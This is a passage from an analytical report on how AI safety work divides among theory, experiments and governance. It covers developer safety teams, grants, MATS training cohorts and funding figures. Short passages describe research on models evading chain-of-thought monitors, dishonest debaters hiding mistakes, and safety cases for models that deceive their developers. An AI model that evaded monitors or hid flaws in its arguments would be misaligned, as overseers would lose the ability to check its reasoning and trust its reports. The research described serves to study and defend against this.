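The increase from 15 to 200 in counts of OpenAI's safety researchers within a year is probably due at least partly to different definitions. McAleese used a narrow definition, while a broader count could include people who build filters for ChatGPT or investigate misuse. Replacing McAleese's 85 people at the three companies with Olson's 373 would lower governance work's share of the field's staff from 45% to 35%.

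Whichever count is right, developers are large funders of technical safety research. In Google DeepMind's hiring post, the writer was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical safety than Google had spent on this one team. If Olson's 373 people cost $500,000 each per year, which is only an assumption, they would cost about $187 million a year before compute. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical work in 2024.

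The table lists the teams or areas of work that each company has named.

| Company | Safety teams or areas of work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Control and monitoring, deep alignment, interpretability, amplified oversight, alignment evaluations, frontier safety, causal alignment |
| OpenAI | Preparedness, interpretability, automating alignment, oversight and control, evaluations, faithfulness and anti-scheming |

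Nearly all of these are empirical. The clearest exception is causal alignment, Google DeepMind's name for its work on what outsiders can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals. "Amplified oversight", which means helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, combines experiments with some theory.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* classifies all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability staff, although interpretability is only one of the teams Anthropic names. The field-wide figure of 122 interpretability FTEs therefore includes people who do other work.

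Published papers aren't a much better measure of staffing, partly because work on a company's own products often produces no paper. The Future of Life Institute counted papers relevant to extreme risks published from 2023 to May 2026, and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Anthropic's annual number rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9, even though Google DeepMind's team grew quickly for at least part of that time.

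Safety teams could grow and still become a smaller share of these companies' staff. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Job postings are weak evidence about staff, though, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

### Why developers favour experiments

Developers have unreleased models and far more compute than most outside researchers. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, used to think it should work on whatever seemed most important, because it could do most projects better than other groups. By February 2025 he had changed his mind, though he still thought highly of the team's ability. Google DeepMind's hiring post says the team's research should either be something the company will eventually want to use or require the company's models, compute or confidential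 knowledge.

Shah argues that plenty of important work meets one of these conditions, and that the remaining work doesn't look much more important. Theory may still be useful, but someone can prove a theorem about idealised agents just as well at a university, so a developer gains little by employing them.

When a team member wants to do work that meets neither condition, Shah is likely to suggest an outside collaboration. In one year, about ten team members supervised roughly 50 outside researchers, and these collaborations produced about 25 papers. This division of labour makes sense only if somebody pays the outside researchers, and theorists have had trouble finding steady funding.

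Access to compute makes experiments attractive, but Shah guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would help the team about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute.

Experiments can also lead to tools a company can use in its products. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features, but got mostly negative results when they tried it on practical tasks. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), they then moved most of their effort to other topics. They helped add probes to Gemini, the company's main model, to detect misuse. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

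The same account describes a broader shift from conceptual approaches towards work on current models. The team previously favoured approaches that might work even for superintelligence and avoided problems that were priorities for Gemini. It now has a "deep alignment" group that chooses projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with Gemini's developers to put them into production. The team expects current models to resemble those that will speed up AI research, and wants to be ready if such models arrive soon. Some of the earlier "conceptual" work also involved experiments, so part of the shift was between kinds of empirical research.

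This shift changes whom the company needs to hire. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for a podcast, reports that the team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting a complicated organisation to adopt obviously useful measures. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) require even researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, which rules out many pure theorists.

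Engineering skills also make it easier to move between safety and other work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led work on training ChatGPT, took charge of the company's alignment research in May 2024. Someone who studies only idealised agents has fewer opportunities to change roles like this within a company.

### Conceptual research inside the companies

Farquhar and Shah believe that their team relies more on conceptual arguments about future AI than the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI do. They admit that looking so far ahead probably made the team late to some useful work on present models. Their comparison is based on their impression of two competitors, and much of the work that the arguments lead to is experimental.

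One example concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers thought it was useless for monitoring because it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The team argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the written steps. It reasoned that a model can't succeed at a hard task without them, so they must contain relevant information. In the team's tests, models struggled to evade monitors when a task required written reasoning.

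Other work is purely theoretical. One example is "debate", in which two AI systems argue about a question so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. A dishonest debater can split an easy problem into many hard parts and hide a mistake in one of them. An honest opponent that has to identify the faulty part may fail, even though it can determine that the conclusion is wrong.

Shah and Farquhar describe a version called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each part instead. If the opponent gives each of 100 parts a 99% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The opponent can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the mistake. To win, the dishonest debater has to show which probability is unreasonable, which is difficult because of the complexity that debater created. This is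 a theoretical advance against one way of cheating, but most of the group's effort still goes into experiments on debate.

Google DeepMind's causal alignment researchers, who proved the theorem described earlier about competent agents, now combine theory with tests of how strongly language models pursue goals. Shallow Review's profile of the company, *Google Deepmind*, lists the Causal Incentives Working Group as one of seven safety teams.

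A safety case is a structured argument, supported by experiments, that a system is safe enough to use. Developers can argue that a model can't do a certain kind of harm (an "inability" case) or that safeguards would catch it (a "control" case). In early 2025, Google DeepMind planned to sketch two safety cases by the end of the year, one for misuse and one for models that deceive their developers. Experiments can measure how often a model evades a monitor, but someone still has to argue that the model was trying its best in the tests and that real use will be similar.

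This conceptual work changes the headcount only slightly. If five of Google DeepMind's staff did theory full time, moving them out of the empirical total would raise agent foundations and other theory from 12 to 17 FTEs, or from 2.0% to 2.8% of McAleese's technical count.

### Policy staff

McAleese lists 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind, separately from their safety researchers. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but left out other developers. McAleese agreed to add more developers, but the list still has no entry for Anthropic.

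A developer's policy staff are harder to count than its researchers because some study what rules would make AI safer, while others represent the company's interests to lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute concludes in its index that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral judge, but a lobbyist isn't doing safety work just because the employer also has a safety team. Removing all 20 policy staff from McAleese's list would lower governance's share of the field only from 45% to 44%.

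Technical teams also do work that supports governance. Google DeepMind's safety researchers helped write the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. The safety team once did most of this work, but many teams across Google now share it. Farquhar and Shah also count tests of dangerous capabilities and a method for measuring AI progress as technical support for governance. Allan Dafoe had a governance team at Google DeepMind and also belonged to the safety team's leadership in 2025.

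### Superalignment and its replacement

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023, for use over those four years.

The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more. If the total had grown tenfold, the team's share would have been 2%.

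The plan was mainly empirical. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. In a December 2023 experiment, it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model. This setup stood in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. GPT-4 did better than its weak supervisor on language tasks, but worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers.

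Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of compute. Leike joined Anthropic, and Schulman joined in August.

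By 2026, OpenAI's two main groups for technical safety research were Safety Systems, led by Johannes Heidecke, and Alignment, led by Mia Glaese. One of their projects is called "Automating Alignment", which suggests that part of the Superalignment plan survived. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI didn't state a fixed share of compute for either group. OpenAI's alignment research therefore continued after the Superalignment team ended, without moving towards theory, but outsiders lost a public commitment they could have used to judge how much the company was spending.

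### What developers pay outsiders to do

In December 2023, OpenAI and former Google head Eric Schmidt launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Its priorities included interpretability and ways for weak supervisors to oversee strong models, so it largely extended the research of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

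OpenAI's superalignment awards continued after its superalignment team disbanded. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a profile of OpenAI's nonprofit on a grant-finding site, lists superalignment awards of $950,000 each to the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University in 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Developers and philanthropists together contributed more than $10 million, at first mainly for evaluating models and attacking them to expose their faults. According to Manifund, the fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025, announced its latest recipients in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. It has reserved the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems, which makes it poorly suited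 to funding open-ended theory.

In 2026, Google DeepMind and several other funders jointly offered up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact, with individual awards of up to $1 million. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that pays out $5–15 million a year, but it cites a third-party website, so this figure needs confirmation.

Smaller forms of support also favour experimental work. Anthropic usually offers outside safety researchers $1,000 of free access to its models, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000. Staff at both companies also mentor fellows, mostly on empirical subjects.

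A clearer case of support for conceptual research came in February 2026, when OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says developers are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It includes conceptual and theoretical work in what independent researchers should explore.

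OpenAI also sees this research as insurance. Progress towards more general AI might depend on breakthroughs that change what alignment requires, and today's methods might then stop working. Researchers who started from different assumptions would be more likely to have something useful. This is a stronger reason to fund theory than comparative advantage alone, because it applies even if the company's own experiments are going well.

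The $7.5 million grant makes up about a fifth of a fund worth more than £27 million and is not reserved for conceptual research. OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects the fund chooses. Even if only a quarter of the grant went to theory, that would be about $1.9 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to agent foundations in 2025.

Developers also pay outsiders for policy work. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI. The grants follow up policy proposals that OpenAI published in April, which recipients may build on or challenge. Most of the work concerns how to share AI's benefits and adapt to its effects, so only part of it would count as governance work on AI safety.

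### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder than any of these programmes. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it has committed a total of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the foundation to lead the resilience work.

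In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides the programme into biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety includes alignment research, independent institutions to evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem.

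In June 2026, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. If the money were split equally among the four areas, which is only a guess, model safety would get about $33 million, three times the size of OpenAI's 2023 grant programme. Nobody outside the foundation can yet say how much would go to theory, experiments or governance.

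The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, but that target counts approved agreements rather than payments, and much of the money is for health and other work outside AI safety. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements but paid out nearly $200 million. The resilience team had only three publicly named members in November and offered no way to apply for AI safety grants, so an independent theorist would have to wait for the foundation to make contact.

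## Which kinds of work do training programmes prepare people for?

Training programmes mostly prepare people for empirical research. The clearest figures come from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In winter 2024–25, 77% of its fellows had mentors who did mainly empirical work, 13% had mentors who studied agency (a largely conceptual subject), and 10% had governance mentors.

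Employers strongly influence this mix. Their staff serve as mentors and advise MATS on which other mentors to accept, and the mentors then choose the fellows.

### How MATS grew

MATS held its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the next one, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, as the first at full scale. *Summer 2026* describes plans for a programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS moved to three cohorts a year that autumn.

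The table below covers seven cohorts. For summer 2023, the cohort's size comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and its mix of projects comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. The other figures are from MATS's pages and reports on each cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | A third of final projects on evaluations or demonstrations, a fifth on interpretability |
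| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | 52% of presentations featured interpretability |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 59 empirical, 10 conceptual, 8 governance |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 126 offers, in overlapping tracks |

Only the winter 2024–25 cohort has a full breakdown of places. MATS put 24 of its fellows under oversight and control, 18 under interpretability and 17 under evaluations, and the table counts all of these as empirical. The 10 fellows counted as conceptual were in a track called "agency", which covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how AI systems could learn human values. Some of that work involves experiments, and some oversight research is theoretical, so the boundary between conceptual and empirical work is rough. Counting evaluations as governance would raise the governance share from 10% to 32% and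 lower the empirical share to 55%.

Conceptual research had a larger share of places at MATS than of jobs in the field. The agency track had 14% of the cohort's technical fellows, while conceptual research made up 5.6% of technical staff under the broadest definition applied to McAleese's 2025 list. The track's 10 fellows outnumbered the 8 FTEs at the three agent foundations groups, so most of the fellows would have needed a grant, a university post or a different kind of work afterwards.

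Governance had 10% of the training places but about 45% of the field's staff. One reason is that MATS struggled to find mentors in governance. Only one of the seven it approached for summer 2023 was interested. By summer 2024, it had at least four governance mentors.

MATS dropped "Theory" from its name but still had a Theory track in summer and autumn 2026, so the new name is poor evidence that its research changed. It advertised itself as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" in September 2024 and was "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security" by 10 May 2026. The change probably came after September 2025, because a listing with a deadline that month, copied by Longterm Wiki, still has the old name, though the listing may have been out of date.

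### Who got into the summer 2026 cohort?

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Removing seven duplicates from the later figure leaves 2,203 people.

Before 2026, each research stream (one or more mentors with a shared agenda) reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. MATS (2026) describes three stages:

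1. Applicants described their background and chose as many of five tracks as they liked. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and 1,991 passed.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and 804 people went on to the next stage.
3. Applicants chose particular streams, and the mentors ranked the people they wanted. They ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

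The scoring formula for empirical applicants gave engineering four times as much weight as mathematics. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The 35% for technical skills consisted of 28% for machine-learning and software engineering together and 7% for mathematics.

The formula also favoured people who already worked on something similar. If an applicant's research experience was in a distant field, MATS multiplied their research-skills score by 0.6. This would reduce a score of 80 to 48 and lower the applicant's total by 16 points. Governance applicants had separate criteria, which replaced technical skills with analytical communication.

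MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down the results by track. In the table below, the waiting list is the number of people mentors ranked minus the number of offers.

| Track chosen | Applicants | Offers | Waiting list | Applicants with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 40 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 39 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 17 | 13 | 3.8% |
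| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 8 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 63 | 5.7% |

The rows add up to more than the totals because most people who chose one track could also choose another, and a person who chose both Empirical and Theory appears in both rows. The rows therefore do not show how many places each track had. Only 19 people received an offer without having chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 successful Theory applicants had also chosen Empirical, and some of them presumably joined empirical streams. If theory streams took only people who had chosen Theory, they had at most 29% of the places, and probably a good deal less.

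The governance figure has a similar range. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* counts 584 people who applied to at least one of the two governance tracks, of whom mentors ranked 39. Since the two tracks had 30 and 25 ranked applicants, 16 people must have been ranked in both. Between 21 and 37 of the offers, or 17–29%, therefore went to people who had chosen a governance track. Even 17% is above the 10% of winter 2024–25, but some of these people may also have joined empirical streams.

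Theory applicants made up 31% of all applicants but 62% of the waiting list. The simplest explanation is that theory mentors found more suitable people than they had room for. Another possibility is that empirical mentors used mathematically able applicants as reserves. If the first explanation is right, adding theory mentors would have increased the number of trained theorists without lowering standards.

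MATS has also selected people using coding tests that may be poor predictors of research performance. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people it accepted had a perfect score on the CodeSignal programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. An analysis of three cohorts found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of participants. The correlation may be weak partly because few people with low scores got in, so participants' scores varied little. The analysis nevertheless recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

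### What employers said they lacked

In winter and spring 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people about which researchers the field needed. They included senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts, and all of them spoke anonymously. The resulting report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), divides researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** develop new ideas that link theory with experiments. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are examples.
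- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. The main example is Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Employers mostly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at AI developers had long backlogs of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 put Amplifiers first because they needed managers. Many interviewees said they wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

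Small organisations had little need for Connectors because most already had one, the founder, and needed people to carry out the founder's ideas. Academics valued Connectors more than the other employers did, but still wanted Iterators most. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals that followed a few established research directions rather than many speculative new ones.

Most Connectors can design and run experiments as well as do conceptual work, so they differ slightly from conceptual researchers. But an employer that isn't hiring Connectors is unlikely to hire someone who only proves theorems.

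One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This seems right, because the interviews are good evidence about current vacancies but can't cover organisations that don't exist yet, and Connectors are the people most likely to found those. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking of the other two types, because the team considered managers its most important hires. The reply was that each manager allows a team to take on 5 to 10 Iterators, so training programmes should still produce more Iterators than managers.

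In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but the main bottleneck was having too few senior people to supervise juniors. Employers therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, and trusted a recommendation from a known colleague more than a degree or a paper.

Most of the technical organisations in this second round expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Nobody has formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, and the 2024 interviewees disagreed in their predictions about future needs. Still, some teams at developers reported that AI had already completely changed how they worked, which gives the expectation some support.

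For governance roles, employers wanted people who had worked in government and knew how agencies and legislatures make decisions. They thought candidates learned this much better inside a congressional office, agency or think tank than by doing a policy project alone. Fellows in MATS's governance track mostly do solo projects. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, they finish with something like a policy memo, a regulatory comment or a technical specification. MATS spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work, so the finding about what governance employers want is less certain.

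### Programmes built for one kind of work

Other programmes specialise. ARENA is an intensive course in London that teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for safety experiments. PIBBSS runs a fellowship in which people from subjects such as biology, economics and philosophy do conceptual and interdisciplinary research. The Centre for the Governance of AI runs fellowships for people entering governance work. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship do mainly empirical research with the company's staff.

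Engineering is the easiest of these skills to teach to many people at once, because students can work through set exercises and see whether their code runs. MATS thinks Iterators are also fairly quick to train. A technically able person with a problem to solve and colleagues to ask can become useful within months. Connectors take much longer, because they learn by reasoning about AI safety with people who have little spare time, and they may produce few results along the way. A programme that has to show results after each cohort therefore has a reason to prefer empirical projects, even if its staff think conceptual work matters just as much.

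The difference is visible within MATS too. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects for its largest empirical stream, and fellows could try projects for about a week before choosing. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, offered a much smaller stream on when people can justifiably trust AI. He considered an applicant's suitability to be roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Someone excellent at one and weak at the other could still be an acceptable fit, but might struggle either to produce proofs or to see which theorems are useful.

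New programmes don't always add mentors to the field. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, ran the Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, and some MATS mentors said in a survey that they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere. In the same survey, 95% of mentors said another fellow would take time from their own projects.

### Where alumni went

Most MATS alumni who answer surveys stay in AI safety, but the published figures don't divide them among conceptual, empirical and governance work. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person worked on AI capabilities.

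People with good news were probably more likely to answer the survey. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share still doing alignment research would be 36% instead of 78%. The true figure is somewhere between, and probably well above 36%, since people ignore surveys for many reasons.

Working independently probably became harder after that survey, because the Long-Term Future Fund cut back its grants. Even in winter 2023–24, MATS found that funding was the only obstacle that worried fellows more at the end of the programme than at the start. A shortage of grants is a greater risk for theorists than for experimenters, who can apply for jobs at AI developers.

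MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. Of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort, the survey lists 94% as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI developer. These categories must overlap or contain errors, so the figures don't establish how many alumni went to developers. The answers about what had helped are more informative. Respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

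In spring 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. It later gave a figure of 75% for those who finished before 2026. The second group includes people who had only just finished, so the lower figure doesn't mean that more alumni are leaving the field.

### Do programmes lead or follow demand?

MATS has described its selection as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, who help choose mentors, who choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors, and 12 advisors from developers, nonprofits, policy institutes and grantmakers rated them out of 10. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of 7 or more, and took some with 5 to 7 to make the research more varied.

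Six of the 12 advisors worked on control or on attacking models to find faults, four on AI governance and one on agent foundations. Conceptual mentors still did not do especially badly. The table compares each track's share at three stages.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% |
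| Evaluations | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Agency | 17% | 16% | 13% |
| Governance | 17% | 16% | 10% |

Governance lost most of its share at the last step, because governance mentors averaged 1.3 fellows each, compared with 2.6 for interpretability mentors. Governance mentors may have wanted fewer fellows, or the advisors may have recommended fewer for them.

The drop in interpretability was partly deliberate. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided that interpretability had too large a share, and planned to reduce it and to support governance mentors. The next winter, it turned down most of the available interpretability mentors, accepting a smaller proportion of them than of any other group.

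MATS can choose its mix of work only when more mentors apply than it has places for. In summer 2022 it accepted every mentor who applied, so the mix depended on who was willing. It accepted about 44% in winter 2024–25 and 27% for winter 2026, so it now has far more freedom to choose. Funders still limit that freedom. MATS has said that the size of a cohort depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors.

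A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* proposed that MATS add many more governance mentors, to bring its mix closer to that of ERA, another research fellowship. The seven tracks in MATS's *Autumn 2026* included two related to governance (Policy and Governance, and Strategy and Forecasting), one for theory, and new ones for biosecurity and for founding organisations and field-building.

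Alumni can also create new demand by founding organisations. MATS's *Winter 2023* names two fellows from that cohort who did so, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus. Apollo's work is mainly empirical, while Timaeus applies mathematical theory to trained networks. Hoogland returned to MATS as a mentor within a year, and Hobbhahn later became one of the advisors who rate mentors. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have helped found AI safety start-ups, so giving a few places to fellows doing unusual research can affect what later cohorts can study.

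## How did the new money of 2025 and 2026 divide?

Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025 and expected to nearly triple them in 2026. Most of the 2025 money that outsiders can trace went to field-building and experiments, and very little went to theory. Funding for theory grew a lot in 2026, mainly through a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that combines theory with experiments. None of the large grants that Coefficient has described is specifically for agent foundations.

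### What Coefficient's totals cover

The broader totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the figures for technical safety alone come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Year | Technical safety, security and field-building | Technical safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
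| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Not published |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

If both sources define technical safety in the same way, security and field-building together received $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, more than technical research received in each year. But technical research grew faster, and its share of the total rose from 27% to 45%.

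All these figures are commitments, and many of the grants last two or three years, so the amount grantees can spend each year has grown less evenly than the figures in the table.

The totals leave out AI policy, which Coefficient Giving handles through separate teams. Caleb Watney took over US AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser in July 2026, and Muehlhauser's team kept governance and international policy, according to Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Coefficient has not published a budget for either team.

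The public grants database allows a rough estimate for 2025. Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million in Coefficient's main AI fund and 43 worth $85.0 million in a second fund for catastrophic risks, a total of $409.3 million. Subtracting the $351 million leaves about $58 million, or 14%, for policy.

That estimate could be far off in either direction. The database omits some grants, and the second fund isn't only for AI. Coefficient also revises the entries. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million, equal to a fifth of the policy estimate.

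For 2026, the database is too incomplete for even a rough estimate. On 1 November it listed $287 million for the two funds, which is less than Coefficient committed in August. The missing grants include three of the four large ones described below, so nobody outside Coefficient can yet sort the 2026 total by kind of work.

### The 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient, opened its call for technical proposals in early 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas in five clusters. It marked its favourite areas and a few for which it would set a high bar.

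| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find and fix weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving developers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the 21 areas is theoretical by name. It concerns inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a neural network to learn one rule rather than another that fits its training data equally well. For example, a model that behaves well throughout training may have learned to be honest, or to be honest only when someone could check. A theory of inductive biases might show which rule training is more likely to produce.

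Two other areas were at least partly conceptual: clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for both areas and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to avoid these two.

A fourth area, which was one of the favourites, mixes theory with experiments. Researchers study how to estimate the chance of a very rare failure from a model's internal structure. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, so researchers need a way to calculate the risk without first observing a failure.

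Between one and four of the 21 areas, or 5–19%, were therefore theoretical. Agent foundations was not on the list. Someone with a theory of idealised agents could have applied with a moonshot or a project outside the list, but Open Philanthropy prioritised projects that fitted its areas.

The number of areas doesn't show how much money each received. Technical giving reached $157 million in 2025 across more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. Coefficient Giving's CEO wrote in a letter that the field now lacked money and talent more than useful research paradigms. A funder that believes this has less reason to pay people to look for new foundations. Still, the funder argued in its 2025 call that making superintelligence safe seems to need a more principled theory of how AI systems behave, so it saw a purpose for theory even while it mostly paid for other things.

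### Six grants from 2025

The table below lists six of the grants from 2025 whose terms are public. They add up to $97.7 million, about a quarter of the grant money that Manifund counted for that year.

| Recipient | Amount | Years | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research and fellowships | $28.7 million | 3 | Mostly empirical, with some governance and field-building |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million | 3 | Field-building |
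| MATS | $23.6 million | 2 | Field-building |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | 2 | Governance |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach | $6.7 million | 2 | Field-building |
| University of Texas at Austin | $1.7 million | 3 | Conceptual |

Field-building received 57% of this money. The six grants aren't a representative sample, and the one to Texas is included only because it funds theory. But the large share for training and events fits the annual totals, in which field-building and security received more than technical research. The MATS amount is less certain than the others because Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* carries a warning that the entry failed a check against its source.

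The largest grant, to FAR.AI, is also the hardest to classify. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how AI systems fail under attack. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists the grant's purposes as a larger technical research team, internships and fellowships, and a governance team. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year, and start a team to work on ways of verifying developers' safety claims. It has not published how much each of these will cost. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists a separate grant for FAR.AI's events.

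Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes the recipient of the governance grant as a think tank that works on AI standards, rules for computing power, and international governance. The grant pays $5.8 million a year, half of what Open Philanthropy gave to all governance work in 2022.

The theory grant supports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* describes the grant's subject as the overlap between AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. The grant is slightly larger than the $1.5 million the Alignment Research Center received in 2022, but it makes up only 1% of Coefficient's technical giving in 2025. Theory's total share is probably higher, since some of the other 200 or so grants probably include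 theory too.

Spread evenly over their terms, the six grants come to $39.5 million a year, or 40% of the headline amount.

### The largest grants of 2026

Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. It has described four of its AI grants from that year, one of which is below $20 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
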